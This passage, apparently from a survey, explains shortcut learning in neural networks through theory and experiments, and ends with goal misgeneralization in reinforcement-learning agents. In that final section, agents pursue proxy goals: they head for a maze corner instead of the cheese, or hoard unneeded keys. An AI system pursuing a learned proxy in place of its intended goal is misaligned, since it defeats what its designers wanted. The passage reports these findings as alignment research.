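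Their experiments with larger networks fit this account, though some also fit simpler explanations. In one, the network had to tell low digits from high ones, and the digits' colour also indicated the label. Accuracy was 91.1 per cent in training and 23.7 per cent after the researchers reversed the link between colour and label. But they had deliberately corrupted a quarter of the labels. Shape could therefore predict at most 75 per cent of them, while colour predicted about 85 per cent, so even an optimal classifier would have used colour.

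Their experiment on celebrity photographs is better evidence, because the network had to recognise blond hair, which is visible in the picture. Only 0.85 per cent of the training photographs showed blond men. The network was right 94.6 per cent of the time overall but 40.4 per cent of the time on blond men.

Pezeshki and colleagues illustrate the problem with a chess book that marks the best move in every position with a red arrow. A network can predict all the moves by following the arrows, and once it does, nothing in the book pushes it to learn chess. The researchers think gradient starvation can sometimes help, because ignoring weaker features can prevent overfitting if the strongest feature remains reliable after training.

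Gradient starvation is incomplete when the data contains counterexamples, which are examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. A network that relies on the shortcut has a negative margin on these examples, so they keep nearly their full influence on training. Their effect on the final solution depends on which classifier gradient descent approaches, out of the many that fit the data.

### The maximum-margin solution

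When a linear classifier can fit all its training data, larger weights can always reduce the cross-entropy loss further, so the weights never converge. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that the ratios between the weights still approach those of the maximum-margin solution, the smallest set of weights (by sum of squares) that gives every training example a margin of at least 1.

For example, let the core feature equal *y* and the shortcut equal 3*y*, where the label *y* is 1 or −1. With weights *u* on the core feature and *v* on the shortcut, the margin on every example is *u* + 3*v*. The options for reaching a margin of 1 are:

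- core feature only: *u* = 1, *v* = 0, with a sum of squares of 1
- shortcut only: *u* = 0, *v* = 1/3, with a sum of squares of about 0.11
- the smallest weights: *u* = 0.1, *v* = 0.3, with a sum of squares of 0.1

Gradient descent approaches a solution in which the core feature contributes 0.1 to the margin and the shortcut contributes 0.9. If the shortcut reverses after training, the margin becomes 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8 and every prediction flips. Both features predict the label perfectly in training, so the model relies more on the shortcut only because the shortcut has a larger scale.

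If the training set also contains one counterexample, where the core feature is still *y* but the shortcut is −3*y*, then its margin, *u* − 3*v*, must also be at least 1. Adding the two conditions gives *u* ≥ 1, so the smallest weights are *u* = 1 and *v* = 0. A single counterexample therefore removes the shortcut from the limiting solution, even if the shortcut agrees with the label in a million other examples. Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) discuss data of this form in *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* and ask why real classifiers rely on shortcuts when this geometry suggests they shouldn't.

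This happens partly because training stops long before it reaches the limit. Suppose the counterexample is one of 100 training examples, both weights start at zero, and gradient descent minimizes the average loss with a step size of 0.1. The approximate contributions to the score are then as follows.

| Training steps | Core feature's contribution | Shortcut's contribution | Margin on the counterexample |
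|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.6 | 3.6 | −3.0 |
| 500 | 1.3 | 3.5 | −2.2 |
| 1,000 | 2.1 | 3.0 | −0.9 |
| 1,500 | 2.7 | 2.7 | about 0 |
| 2,000 | 3.1 | 2.6 | 0.5 |

At first, the 99 ordinary examples increase the shortcut's weight three times as fast as the core feature's. They then lose most of their influence, and the counterexample corrects the weights, but slowly, because it is only one hundredth of the data. At 1,000 steps, training accuracy is 99 per cent and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to about 0.02, so stopping there would look reasonable. But the classifier would get every example wrong if the shortcut reversed. By 2,000 steps it gets the counterexample right, but the shortcut still supplies nearly half the score on ordinary examples.

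A model can also fit counterexamples without giving up the shortcut. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained a linear classifier on 1,000 examples. The core feature equalled *y*, and the shortcut was 10*y* in 90 per cent of cases and −10*y* in the rest, which gave about 100 counterexamples. The other 298 coordinates were random noise. Contrary to the reasoning above, the classifier still relied on the shortcut. After 50,000 passes through the data, it fitted every training example but got fewer than 40 per cent right on test data in which the shortcut was usually reversed.

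The noise coordinates explain the difference. No two examples have the same noise, so the classifier can fit the counterexamples by combining their noise patterns into its weights. With *d* noise coordinates, this raises the margins on the counterexamples by an amount proportional to *d*, but changes the margins on other examples by only about √*d*. When *d* is large, the classifier needs smaller weights to use the shortcut and memorise the counterexamples' noise than to use the core feature.

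Puli and colleagues proved that the maximum-margin solution depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when counterexamples make up less than a tenth of the data, the number of dimensions is large relative to the number of counterexamples, and the shortcut's scale is large enough. The theorem does not give the constants, so we cannot use it to calculate how many dimensions are enough. It covers some cases with fewer weights than training examples, so shortcut learning does not require an oversized model.

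These linear classifiers had a strong bias, whereas Hermann and colleagues found linear models nearly unbiased. The difference probably comes from the data. In their experiments, both features were noisy and the classes overlapped, so the loss had a single minimum, and scaling a feature up only scaled its weight down. When the core feature predicts the label perfectly, infinitely many linear classifiers fit the data, and training's tendency toward small weights determines which one it finds.

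Hermann and colleagues proved that linear networks have no availability bias, but this follows almost directly from their assumption that the data is tightly clustered. Under that assumption, rescaling a feature only multiplies a linear network's whole output by a constant, which doesn't affect their measure of sensitivity.

### A proof for networks that learn their own features

Many of these proofs concern linear models or treat a network as linear in its weights. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) analyses an ordinary two-layer ReLU network with both layers trained together.

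Each input is a list of *d* numbers, all 1 or −1. The label is 1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive or (XOR) rule. Neither of the two predicts the label on its own. The third number is the shortcut, which equals the label except in a fraction λ of examples. The remaining numbers are irrelevant. The network trains with cross-entropy loss on fresh examples at every step, so memorising them would not help.

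LaBonte and Muthukumar proved that the network learns the shortcut. As *d* grows, its accuracy approaches 100 per cent on examples where the shortcut is right and zero on those where it is wrong. Without the shortcut, the same amount of training would have been enough to learn XOR.

The shortcut correlates with the label from the start, so its weights begin growing exponentially almost at once. The weights for XOR can grow at a similar exponential rate, but their initial push is smaller by a factor of about √*d*. By the time they could catch up, the network has large margins on most examples, so the gradient that would strengthen the XOR weights has shrunk. This is gradient starvation, now proved for a network whose features change during training.

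The theorem requires λ to be much smaller than 1/log *d*, so the share of counterexamples in the data approaches zero as *d* grows. It also assumes small initial weights, large batches and a network width within a certain range. It describes the network at a particular point in training and doesn't cover what would happen if training continued.

When the share of counterexamples stays fixed, LaBonte and Muthukumar expect the network to learn XOR eventually. In this case, the shortcut stops growing once the pull of the counterexamples balances that of the other examples. In a simplified model of one neuron, the XOR weights then grow exponentially at a rate of

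2λ(1 − λ) log((1 − λ)/λ)

This rate is about 0.40 when counterexamples make up 10 per cent of the data and about 0.014 when they make up 0.1 per cent, so learning is nearly 30 times slower with fewer counterexamples. In simulations with *d* = 100 and enough counterexamples, some neurons learned the XOR rule after about 500 steps while others kept the shortcut, and the network came to classify both kinds of example correctly. There is no full proof for this case.

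### Shortcuts in the neural tangent kernel

The neural tangent kernel measures how much a small training step on one example changes the network's output on another. In very wide networks, it stays almost constant during training. Researchers can then break the network's output into patterns across the data, called eigenfunctions. The network learns each pattern at a speed proportional to a number called its eigenvalue. Under squared-error loss, if one pattern's eigenvalue is ten times another's, 63 per cent of the slower pattern's error remains when 99 per cent of the faster pattern's error has gone.

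Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, worked out these patterns for linear networks. They assumed the data form round clusters, that most examples belong to clusters defined by the shortcut, and that the cluster centres are about equally far from zero. Patterns aligned with larger clusters have larger eigenvalues, so the network learns the shortcut first.

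The shortcut can also keep more influence after training. Suppose the cluster centres are at right angles, each at distance 1 from zero. If a cluster contains a share π of the examples and the variance within clusters is σ², the final weight on its direction has size π/(σ² + π). With no variance, clusters holding 90 and 10 per cent of the data both get a weight of 1. With a variance of 1, the weights are 0.47 and 0.09. The variance reduces the smaller cluster's weight more because that cluster has fewer examples.

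Lim and colleagues conclude that the preference for maximum margins is not the only cause of shortcut learning. Their formula is for squared-error loss, which penalises margins both above and below 1. They also proved that cross-entropy training with a strong enough penalty on large outputs leads to the same solution, so a linear network can still depend on the shortcut when nothing rewards larger margins.

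Puli and colleagues, by contrast, proved that a classifier with equal margins on all training examples uses only the core feature. Both results can hold, because their proof assumes a noiseless core feature and more examples than dimensions. In the scattered clusters, no linear classifier gives every example the same margin.

To test the idea on real photographs, Lim and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on Waterbirds and the celebrity photographs. The shortcut labels aligned more closely than the true labels with the largest eigenfunctions of the network's kernel. This is only modest support for the idea, because they chose the shortcut labels based on the network's predictions on test images. In another test, they added a patch to the corner of handwritten digits as a shortcut. Larger patches aligned more closely, much as the larger circle was more available in the earlier experiments.

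The analysis is also limited because its prediction about learning speed assumes an infinitely wide network. Moving a cluster's centre further from zero raises the eigenvalue but can lower the final weight, so we may not be able to tell from the eigenvalues alone how much a feature matters after training. A strong shortcut can also prevent the measure from detecting a weaker one.

The noise in gradient descent may matter too. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (Li, Gai and Zhang, 2026) models training as a competition between examples that push the network towards the core feature and examples that push it towards the shortcut. In this model, updates computed from the whole dataset favour the shortcut, while noisier updates from small batches favour the core feature. In experiments on coloured digits, networks trained with smaller batches also showed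 less shortcut bias. The theory assumes squared-error loss and a network that already contains separate parts for the two features. LaBonte and Muthukumar's network also trained on batches and still learned the shortcut, but their theorem requires batches large enough to remove most of the noise.

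## Design choices that shift learning towards the core feature

Batch size is one of many settings that can change how much a network relies on a shortcut. Researchers have also changed the architecture, the training objective and the optimiser, and some choose between solutions after training. Several of the most effective methods change the bias and also give the learner information about which feature the designers want.

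### Changing the bias or supplying the answer

If every training photograph in Waterbirds showed a landbird on land or a waterbird on water, the labels would be the same whether the designers wanted to classify birds or backgrounds. Widening the network or changing the optimiser would alter only the inductive bias. It would produce the same classifier whichever goal the designers had, because neither change depends on what they want.

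Suppose the designers add disambiguating examples, such as photographs of landbirds on water. The labels they choose depend on whether they want the model to classify the bird or the background, so these examples supply information that the original data lacked. Group labels, which record whether each example has the usual background, also supply this information. So does a balanced dataset, in which the background no longer predicts the label, because whoever balances it has to know that the background is the shortcut.

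Supplied information usually helps only with shortcuts that someone has noticed. Changing the inductive bias might also help with unnoticed ones, but only when the core feature happens to be the kind that the new bias favours.

Some methods fall between changing the inductive bias and adding information about the intended feature. Researchers who try eight learning rates and keep the one that performs best on examples where the shortcut fails are using such information to choose the bias, though a choice among eight options conveys at most three bits. Other methods add no labels but give more weight to training examples that contradict the shortcut, so they work only if the training data already contains some.

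### Shape and texture

The best-known test of bias in image models sets an object's shape against its surface texture. Geirhos and colleagues (2019), in *ImageNet-Trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, made pictures such as a cat with elephant skin. When people's answers matched either the shape or the texture, they matched the shape about 96 per cent of the time. For ResNet-50, a standard network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photographs, the figure was about 22 per cent.

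Geirhos and colleagues then repainted the training photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings. A network with the same architecture, trained on these images, chose the shape about 81 per cent of the time. Repainting makes texture useless as a clue, so it adds information about which feature the designers want the network to use. The result also shows that the architecture alone does not determine the preference for texture.

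In *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2020) compared possible causes of this bias. Changing the architecture or the objective had small effects, and networks with every combination of the two still classified mostly by texture. Adding blur, noise and colour distortion to the training images, and cropping them less severely, had a much larger effect and produced networks that classified mostly by shape.

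Much larger models favour shape more strongly, as people do. Dehghani and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters*, reported that their model chose the shape 87 per cent of the time. It had also trained on billions of images, so the result does not separate the effect of size from that of data. Large pretrained image generators also favour shape when researchers use them as classifiers, and the cause is equally uncertain. However, shape is not always the core feature. A system that sorts fabrics needs texture, so a bias towards shape would make it worse.

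The activation function also affects the bias. Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, searched automatically for better activation functions. They represented each function as about 50 points joined by straight lines. An inner loop trained a network from random weights with the activation function fixed, and an outer loop moved the points to reduce the network's error on held-out data.

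On standard image classification, the search for activation functions gained very little. It started from ReLU and ended close to GeLU, a smooth variant already in wide use. When the network instead had to output the class number of the same images as a quantity, learned activation functions clearly improved accuracy, and the more accurate networks computed more complex functions. On 16 tabular datasets, learned activation functions closed the gap between neural networks and decision trees, although the simplest functions did best on some of these datasets.

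Teney and colleagues also report that, on data with shortcuts, different learned activation functions steer networks towards different image features. If the shortcut fails in the held-out data, the search for an activation function uses information about which feature to favour, and the function carries that information into later training runs, so the change is not purely one of bias.

### Classifiers that model the input

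A standard classifier learns p(*y* | *x*), the probability of a label *y* given an input *x*. A generative classifier learns p(*x* | *y*), the probability of the input given the label, and chooses the label that best accounts for the input. Li, Kumar and Pathak (2025), in *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions*, built such classifiers from modern generative models. For images, they used diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. They added noise to a test picture and chose the label that helped the model remove it most accurately. For text, they tried each label at the start of the text and chose the one that made the words most probable.

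All models were trained from scratch and tuned on ordinary validation data, with no knowledge of the shortcut, so the method changes only the bias. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Shifted" means data from a new source, or the group of examples on which the classifier does worst, such as landbirds on water.

| Task | Standard, ordinary test | Generative, ordinary test | Standard, shifted | Generative, shifted |
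|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds (Waterbirds) | 88.8 | 96.8 | 32.2 | 79.4 |
| Hair colour in celebrity photographs | 92.4 | 91.2 | 50.5 | 69.4 |
| Tissue slides from a new hospital | 95.2 | 98.3 | 78.3 | 90.8 |
| Satellite images | 51.1 | 62.8 | 27.5 | 35.8 |
| Toxic comments | 90.6 | 79.8 | 53.3 | 61.4 |

The generative classifier did better on all five shifted tests, but not always by much. On the celebrity photographs, a standard classifier trained on equal numbers from each class reached 68.9 per cent, almost the same as the generative one. On toxic comments, the generative classifier was more accurate under shift but nearly 11 points less accurate without it. Generative classifiers are also slow, because they have to evaluate the input once for every possible label, and diffusion models need many evaluations per label.

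On images, the generative model was about 15 times as large as the smallest standard network. Making the standard networks larger did not help on Waterbirds, which suggests that size doesn't explain the difference, though the two kinds of model also differ in architecture.

The comparison is cleaner in the text experiments, where Li and colleagues trained the same transformer to predict the words of a comment and its label, with the label either first or last. Worst-group accuracy was 61.4 per cent with the label first and 35.4 per cent with it last. A transformer trained only to predict the label scored 35.7 per cent.

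The two orderings describe the same joint distribution, because p(*x*) p(*y* | *x*) = p(*y*) p(*x* | *y*), so perfect models of either kind would classify every comment identically. The 26-point gap therefore comes from differences in how imperfect models generalize, which makes it an unusually clear example of inductive bias.

The label-last model also modelled the whole input but gained nothing, which rules out the explanation that modelling the whole input is enough to teach better features. Li and colleagues think the generative objective helps because it avoids gradient starvation. When the label comes first, the model can learn to use it better at every word, and the gradient from ordinary examples did not shrink.

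A classifier that learns both features can still rely on the shortcut unless it gives the core feature more weight. Li and colleagues studied this with linear discriminant analysis, a generative method that models each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. When features are independent within each class, the method weights each one by the difference between its class averages divided by its variance within a class.

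In their example, the core feature averages 1 in one class and −1 in the other, with standard deviation σ. The shortcut is *B* or −*B* and matches the label 90 per cent of the time, so its class averages are 0.8*B* and −0.8*B* and its variance is 0.36*B*². With unlimited data, the typical contributions to the score are:

- core feature: 2/σ²
- shortcut: (1.6*B* / 0.36*B*²) × *B* ≈ 4.4

*B* cancels out, so making the shortcut larger does not make the classifier rely on it more, unlike in the networks that Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues tested. When σ is 0.15, the core feature contributes about 89 and the shortcut hardly matters.

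When σ is 0.6, the core feature contributes only 5.6, and the classifier gets about 63 per cent of counterexamples right. With logistic regression, the standard discriminative method, the shortcut would contribute ln 9, or about 2.2, and the classifier would get about 84 per cent right. The generative method does worse here because it assumes the two-valued shortcut follows a bell curve and overestimates how informative it is.

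Li and colleagues' simulations on limited data show the same reversal. At σ = 0.15, the generative method put almost no weight on the shortcut after 16 examples, while logistic regression needed thousands. At σ = 0.6, the generative method did worse on both ordinary and shifted data. It is biased towards features that vary little within a class, so it favours the core feature only when that feature varies less than the shortcut.

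### Language modelling and the rule for forming questions

English questions provide a test in which one rule is clearly right and the other seems simpler. To turn "My walrus does move" into a question, a speaker moves "does" to the front. The linear rule is to move the first auxiliary verb in the sentence, while the hierarchical rule is to move the auxiliary of the main clause. Both give the right answer for "My walrus does move the dogs that do wait", but in "My walrus who doesn't sing does move", the linear rule wrongly moves "doesn't".

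In 2020, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to convert statements into questions, using only examples that fit both a hierarchical rule and a linear one. The networks did not learn the hierarchical rule unless they had a tree-shaped architecture and received the grammatical structure of each sentence. Petty and Frank (2021), in *Transformers Generalize Linearly*, found that transformers also failed to learn it. In 2023, Murty and colleagues reported that transformers did learn the hierarchical rule if training continued long after they had fitted the training data.

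Ahuja, Balachandran and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Syntax Without Planting Trees*, traced the disagreement to the training objective. The earlier networks had learned to produce the question from the statement, while Murty's had trained as language models, which predict every word of both the statement and the question. They trained small transformers with five objectives on the same 100,000 examples. The transformers trained as language models chose the right auxiliary in about 76 per cent of the sentences that separate the two rules, averaged over five random seeds, which was the best result of the five objectives. A recurrent network also learned the hierarchical rule when trained as a language model.

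The average combines seeds that reached 100 per cent with others that scored much lower, so the objective makes the hierarchical rule more likely but does not guarantee it. By comparison, Ahuja and colleagues achieved perfect generalization by adding 10,000 disambiguating examples to the training data.

Their explanation is that the linear rule is simple only for deciding which verb to move. A language model has to account for all the words, and phrase structure may describe whole sentences more briefly. They tested this on a related task, in which a verb must agree with its subject (the hierarchical rule) or with the nearest noun (the linear rule). They wrote a grammar for each rule and compared the grammars' Bayesian posteriors.

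When the training data had 120 types of sentence, the linear grammar fitted it 23 nats better than the hierarchical grammar, but the hierarchical grammar was 252 nats simpler. Transformers trained on these sentences generalized hierarchically. Transformers trained on the same number of sentences but only 12 types showed no preference for either rule. With those 12 types, the grammar with the highest posterior was a cruder one that lets any kind of word follow any other.

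The posterior only partly matches the transformers' behavior. With 12 types, the hierarchical grammar still beat the linear one by 17 nats, a factor of about 24 million, yet the transformers did not prefer it. The test also covers only two datasets, and the researchers wrote both grammars by hand.

The results for question formation and toxic comments seem to conflict on whether modelling the input helps. In the question task, the statement comes before the answer, so a language model learns p(*x*) and then p(*y* | *x*). The same ordering gave no improvement on toxic comments. One possible reason is that the structure that predicts the words of a statement also determines the right question, while a model can predict most of the words in a comment without representing whether the comment is toxic. If so, modelling the input helps when the core feature is also useful for describing the input,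 and designers would have to check this for each task.

Predicting the whole input may not be necessary, even for questions. A 12-layer transformer that predicted only the question, one word at a time, averaged 60 per cent, with perfect scores on three of its five seeds. Some models of this kind did as well as full language models at forming German questions and at turning active sentences into passive ones.

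### Learning rates and sharpness-aware training

The learning rate sets how far each update moves the weights. In *Large Learning Rates Simultaneously Achieve Robustness to Spurious Correlations and Compressibility*, Barsbey, Prieto and colleagues (2025) varied it on datasets that pair a simple shortcut with a harder core feature. They found that networks generally relied less on the shortcut as the learning rate rose, up to the point where training became unstable. The table gives the lowest and highest accuracy they obtained by changing only the learning rate. In the first four rows, the shortcut carries no information about the correct label in the test data. The last row gives accuracy on the worst group.

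| Data | Network | Lowest (%) | Highest (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coloured digits | ResNet-18 | 68.3 | 91.5 |
| Two digits, the brighter one a shortcut | ResNet-50 | 42.0 | 95.7 |
| Digit (shortcut) with a photograph | ResNet-18 | 26.2 | 47.5 |
| Digit (shortcut) with a photograph | fully connected | 35.2 | 35.4 |
| Celebrity photographs | transformer | 40.9 | 48.2 |

The effect of a larger learning rate ranges from more than 50 points to almost nothing. The fully connected network gained nothing, even though a quarter of its training examples were counterexamples, a larger share than the other networks had.

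Barsbey and colleagues attribute the effect to those counterexamples. Early in training, the network follows the shortcut and misclassifies them. A large learning rate makes its scores grow quickly, so it becomes confident in these errors. Suppose that 2.5 per cent of examples are counterexamples, and that the margin is 1 on ordinary examples and −1 on counterexamples. Under cross-entropy loss, the counterexamples then contribute about 7 per cent of the total gradient magnitude with respect to the network's scores. If all the scores become five times as large, they contribute about 79 per cent. The large updates that follow disrupt the parts of the network that use the shortcut. With a small learning rate, the network can keep the shortcut and memorise the counterexamples.

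In their experiments, accuracy without the shortcut correlated very strongly with the peak share of the training loss that came from counterexamples. So a large learning rate seems to work by amplifying information already in the data. This mechanism has nothing to amplify if no training example contradicts the shortcut, as in CoinRun with every coin at the end of the level.

Another change to the optimiser is sharpness-aware minimisation, which computes each update at a nearby setting of the weights where the loss is higher. This favours solutions whose loss changes little when the weights do. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Enhances Feature Quality via Balanced Learning* (2024) argues that the method suppresses features the network has already learned well, giving it more opportunity to learn others.

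Barsbey and colleagues included an adaptive version of the method in a comparison using ResNet-18. On coloured digits, accuracy ranged from 68.7 to 91.0 per cent depending on the method's strength, and the top figure was close to the 92.2 per cent reached with the best learning rate. On digits paired with photographs, the method reached only 34.1 per cent, compared with 47.5 per cent for the best learning rate. A method that works on one shortcut can thus be much less effective on another, even with the same network.

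### Using features the network has already learned

A network that relies on a shortcut may still have learned the core feature. Its last layer combines the features that earlier layers compute, and may give the core feature too little weight. Kirichenko and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Last Layer Re-Training Is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* by keeping the earlier layers of a trained network fixed and retraining only the last layer on balanced data. Retraining this way can work only if the earlier layers already compute something that tracks the core feature.

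Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, measured how much of the extra error caused by a shortcut comes from the last layer. They trained the earlier layers on data with a shortcut while training the last layer on clean data, and compared the errors with those of networks trained entirely on clean or entirely on skewed data. They used four architectures and three image tasks. When the shortcut held in nearly all the skewed data, a clean last layer removed between 67 and 88 per cent of the extra error. For ResNet-18 on Waterbirds, the error was 2.1 per cent after clean training and 18.2 per cent after skewed training. A clean last layer removed 67 per cent of the difference, leaving an error of about 7.4 per cent.

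These networks had already trained on ImageNet and probably learned many of their core features there. If a network has never learned the core feature, a new last layer cannot use it.

Last-layer retraining also depends on the balanced data. Li and colleagues tested a version without group labels, which could balance only the classes. On the celebrity photographs it raised worst-group accuracy from 50.5 to 68.9 per cent, but on Waterbirds it scored 31.6 per cent, slightly below ordinary training. The method is therefore mainly a way to use supplied group labels with less computation, since it adjusts far fewer weights than training a new network would.

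Language models can contain both solutions too. Ahuja and colleagues studied a transformer partway through training on the question task, when it got about 5 per cent of the separating sentences right. They switched off some of its attention heads, the components that let the model combine information from different words, and the remaining network got close to 100 per cent right. Switching off a different set of heads left a network that followed the linear rule perfectly. They could still find both networks throughout the rest of training, even as the full model moved towards the hierarchical rule. The same procedure found neither rule in untrained networks.

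The heads for the hierarchical rule were chosen using 100 sentences on which the two rules give different answers. These sentences showed which rule to select, but the network could already apply it. When a transformer was instead trained with the 10,000 disambiguating examples, a search over 128 settings of the procedure found no part of the transformer that followed the linear rule.

Other methods train several solutions that disagree. *Diversify and Disambiguate* (DivDis; Lee, Yao and Finn, 2023) gives one network several output heads (separate final classifiers). Every head has to fit the labelled training data, and the training also rewards the heads for making different predictions on unlabelled data from the new conditions. A person can then label a few examples on which the heads disagree and keep the head that gets them right.

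If one head classifies by the bird and another by the background, a single labelled picture of a landbird on water is enough to choose between them. Training the heads needs no information about which feature the designers want. But the unlabelled data has to include birds on unusual backgrounds. If every bird has its usual background, at least one head is wrong whenever two disagree, and their disagreement may have nothing to do with birds or backgrounds. The heads may also learn different shortcuts, such as the colour and the brightness of the background, so that none of them uses the feature the designers want.

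### Why a fix for one network may not suit another

Tsoy and Konstantinov found that no single part of a network accounted for the whole effect of a shortcut. They divided each network into six blocks of layers and trained some blocks on clean data and others on skewed data. Earlier blocks mostly contributed by making the shortcut available, and later ones by losing or underusing the core feature. Designers therefore may not be able to prevent shortcut learning by protecting one fixed part of the network, for example by freezing it or lowering its learning rate.

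The blocks where a model learned the shortcut varied with the task and the architecture. When the shortcut was a small digit blended into the corner of each picture, a vision transformer learned it mainly in its second and third blocks, which accounted for 80 per cent of this part of the effect. In VGG-11, an older convolutional network, the fourth block accounted for 72 per cent. When the shortcut was gender in the celebrity photographs, the fifth block contributed about 60 per cent in all four architectures. Freezing the second and third blocks might therefore keep the transformer from relying on the digit but do little to keep it from relying on gender.

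Medical images give a similar result. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) added artificial shortcuts to chest X-rays. Faint noise spread over the whole image made the network overconfident from its earliest layers, while shortcuts confined to one place made it overconfident mainly in later layers.

Tsoy and Konstantinov also tested whether their measurements could predict which fixes would work. The measurements helped predict the effect of changing the learning rate of particular blocks, with models that explained 36 per cent of the variation for increases and 54 per cent for decreases, but they did not help predict the effect of changing weight decay. A designer who has measured where a shortcut enters can therefore only partly predict what will remove it. The measurements also required a clean version of the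 training data, so someone had to have identified the shortcut already.

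## Which goal reinforcement-learning agents pick when two fit

An image classifier gives one answer per picture, whereas a reinforcement-learning agent makes a series of choices, each of which changes what it sees next. If a single target explains most of those choices, even from new starting points, it makes sense to call that target the agent's goal. An agent can use a feature to locate something, but a goal also guides what the agent does about it over many steps.

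An agent's goal is easier to infer from a series of choices than from one. Suppose a maze has five forks, each with one branch towards some cheese and one towards a corner, and an agent takes the branch towards its goal 90 per cent of the time. A corner-seeking agent is 9⁵ (about 59,000) times as likely as a cheese-seeking one to take the corner branch at all five forks, but only 9 times as likely to take it at a single fork.

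### A test for goal-directed behaviour

Langosco and colleagues build their formal definition of goal misgeneralization on this kind of inference, using the comparison described earlier between a goal-seeking and a fixed-response explanation of an agent's path. For a path τ, the first explanation averages over possible reward functions *R*, and the second over devices *d*, which are fixed rules for responding to observations:

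p_agent(τ) = Σ η(*R*) p(τ | *R*), summed over reward functions

p_device(τ) = Σ η(*d*) p(τ | *d*), summed over devices

A policy misgeneralizes its goal if it earns low reward in the new environment and p_agent(τ) is higher than p_device(τ) on average over its paths τ. Bayes' rule then gives each candidate goal *R* a probability proportional to η(*R*) p(τ | *R*), where η(*R*) is the goal's prior probability.

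In the grid-world check, the possible goals were the open squares, all equally likely in advance, and the device could see only what kind of square it was facing. Paths toward either the target's actual location or its old one counted as goal-directed, so the low reward, rather than this comparison, distinguishes a wrong goal from a right one.

### Corners and keys

In CoinRun, the proxy was moving right. Langosco and colleagues also trained an agent to find cheese in randomly generated mazes. During training, the cheese was always in the upper right corner. When they later moved it to random places, the agent ignored it and went to the corner.

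The researchers then trained more agents with the cheese anywhere within a region around that corner, enlarging the region from one agent to the next. Agents trained with larger regions performed better when the cheese could be anywhere in the maze. But the agents kept using location as a proxy until the region was quite large. The researchers found this somewhat surprising, because going to the corner was by then an imperfect way to find cheese.

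In another experiment, the proxy was collecting keys, a step toward the intended goal of opening chests. The agent earned reward only for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before it opened the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys displayed in its own inventory at the edge of the screen.

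Langosco and colleagues expect agents to learn proxies that are simpler than the intended goal or that come up more often during an episode. For example, an agent may encounter keys more often than rewards. They did not vary simplicity or frequency on its own, so their experiments illustrate this expectation but do not test it.

An agent may also have more than one proxy. The researchers conclude from the mismatch between actor and critic in CoinRun that the two parts have different inductive biases. The actor might therefore fail to learn the intended goal even if the critic had learned it.

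### Whether bias only breaks ties

One intuitive view is that training first narrows the options to the policies that earn the most reward, and inductive bias then determines which of the tied policies the agent learns. The cheese maze has become the main test case for this view.

Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that Langosco's team had trained on mazes with cheese anywhere in the upper right 5×5 squares. They ran it in mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the upper right corner split, leaving out those with cheese in the training region. The mouse reached the cheese in 71.4 per cent of the remaining 5,239 runs. In others it went towards the corner, and sometimes it ended up at neither.

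Its choice was partly predictable. A statistical model using three distances predicted whether the mouse would reach the cheese with 82.4 per cent accuracy, compared with 71.4 per cent for always guessing that it would. The distances were:

- from the corner to the cheese, in a straight line
- from the fork to the cheese, along the path
- from the fork to the cheese, in a straight line

The mouse was more likely to go for cheese that was close to it or close to the corner. In an earlier post with the same title as the paper, Turner, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) show it taking a four-square detour for cheese in one maze but not a two-square detour in another, where the cheese was further from the corner. They say too little training does not explain this.

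The straight-line distance from the fork is the most interesting of the three, because an agent that aimed only to reach cheese quickly would use path length instead. *Behavioural Statistics for a Maze-Solving Agent* (Grietzer and Turner, 2023) found strong evidence that the other two distances have an effect, but only weak evidence for this one. The later paper reports that the effect of straight-line distance remains after controlling for path length, and that the findings mostly hold across more than a dozen networks trained with different cheese regions.

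The network's internals show that it did detect the cheese. At a layer about halfway through, 11 of the 128 channels (grids of numbers that roughly correspond to places in the maze) tracked the cheese's position. Mini and colleagues replaced these channels' values with values from another maze. The mouse's most likely move at the fork changed in 40 per cent of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11 per cent when it was in the same place. Setting just one of the 32,768 numbers at that layer often drew the mouse to a chosen spot. Moving the real cheese was more effective, so the network must have had other ways of tracking it.

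A reader of the post objected that these channels may only record where the cheese is, which would be a belief rather than a motivation. The reply was that a motivation is just the computation that moves the mouse toward the cheese, and that the channels are part of that computation. On either view, the network used the cheese's location to decide where to go, though in some mazes the corner influenced it more.

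This is some evidence against the tie-breaker view. The cheese could be anywhere in a 5×5 region, so a mouse that went to the corner square and stopped would usually have missed it. "Go to the corner" therefore did not tie with "go to the cheese". If reward alone had determined which of those two goals the network learned, it would have learned to seek cheese everywhere.

But training selects policies, and a single policy can combine the two goals. For example, a mouse could head for the upper right until the cheese is near and then go to the cheese. In training it would earn about as much reward as a pure cheese-seeker, because the cheese was always in that region. In new mazes it would behave roughly as this network did, collecting cheese near the corner or near its path and ignoring cheese elsewhere. The maze results therefore rule out a choice between two goals that a person would name,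 but they are compatible with inductive bias determining which of several policies with nearly equal reward the network learned.

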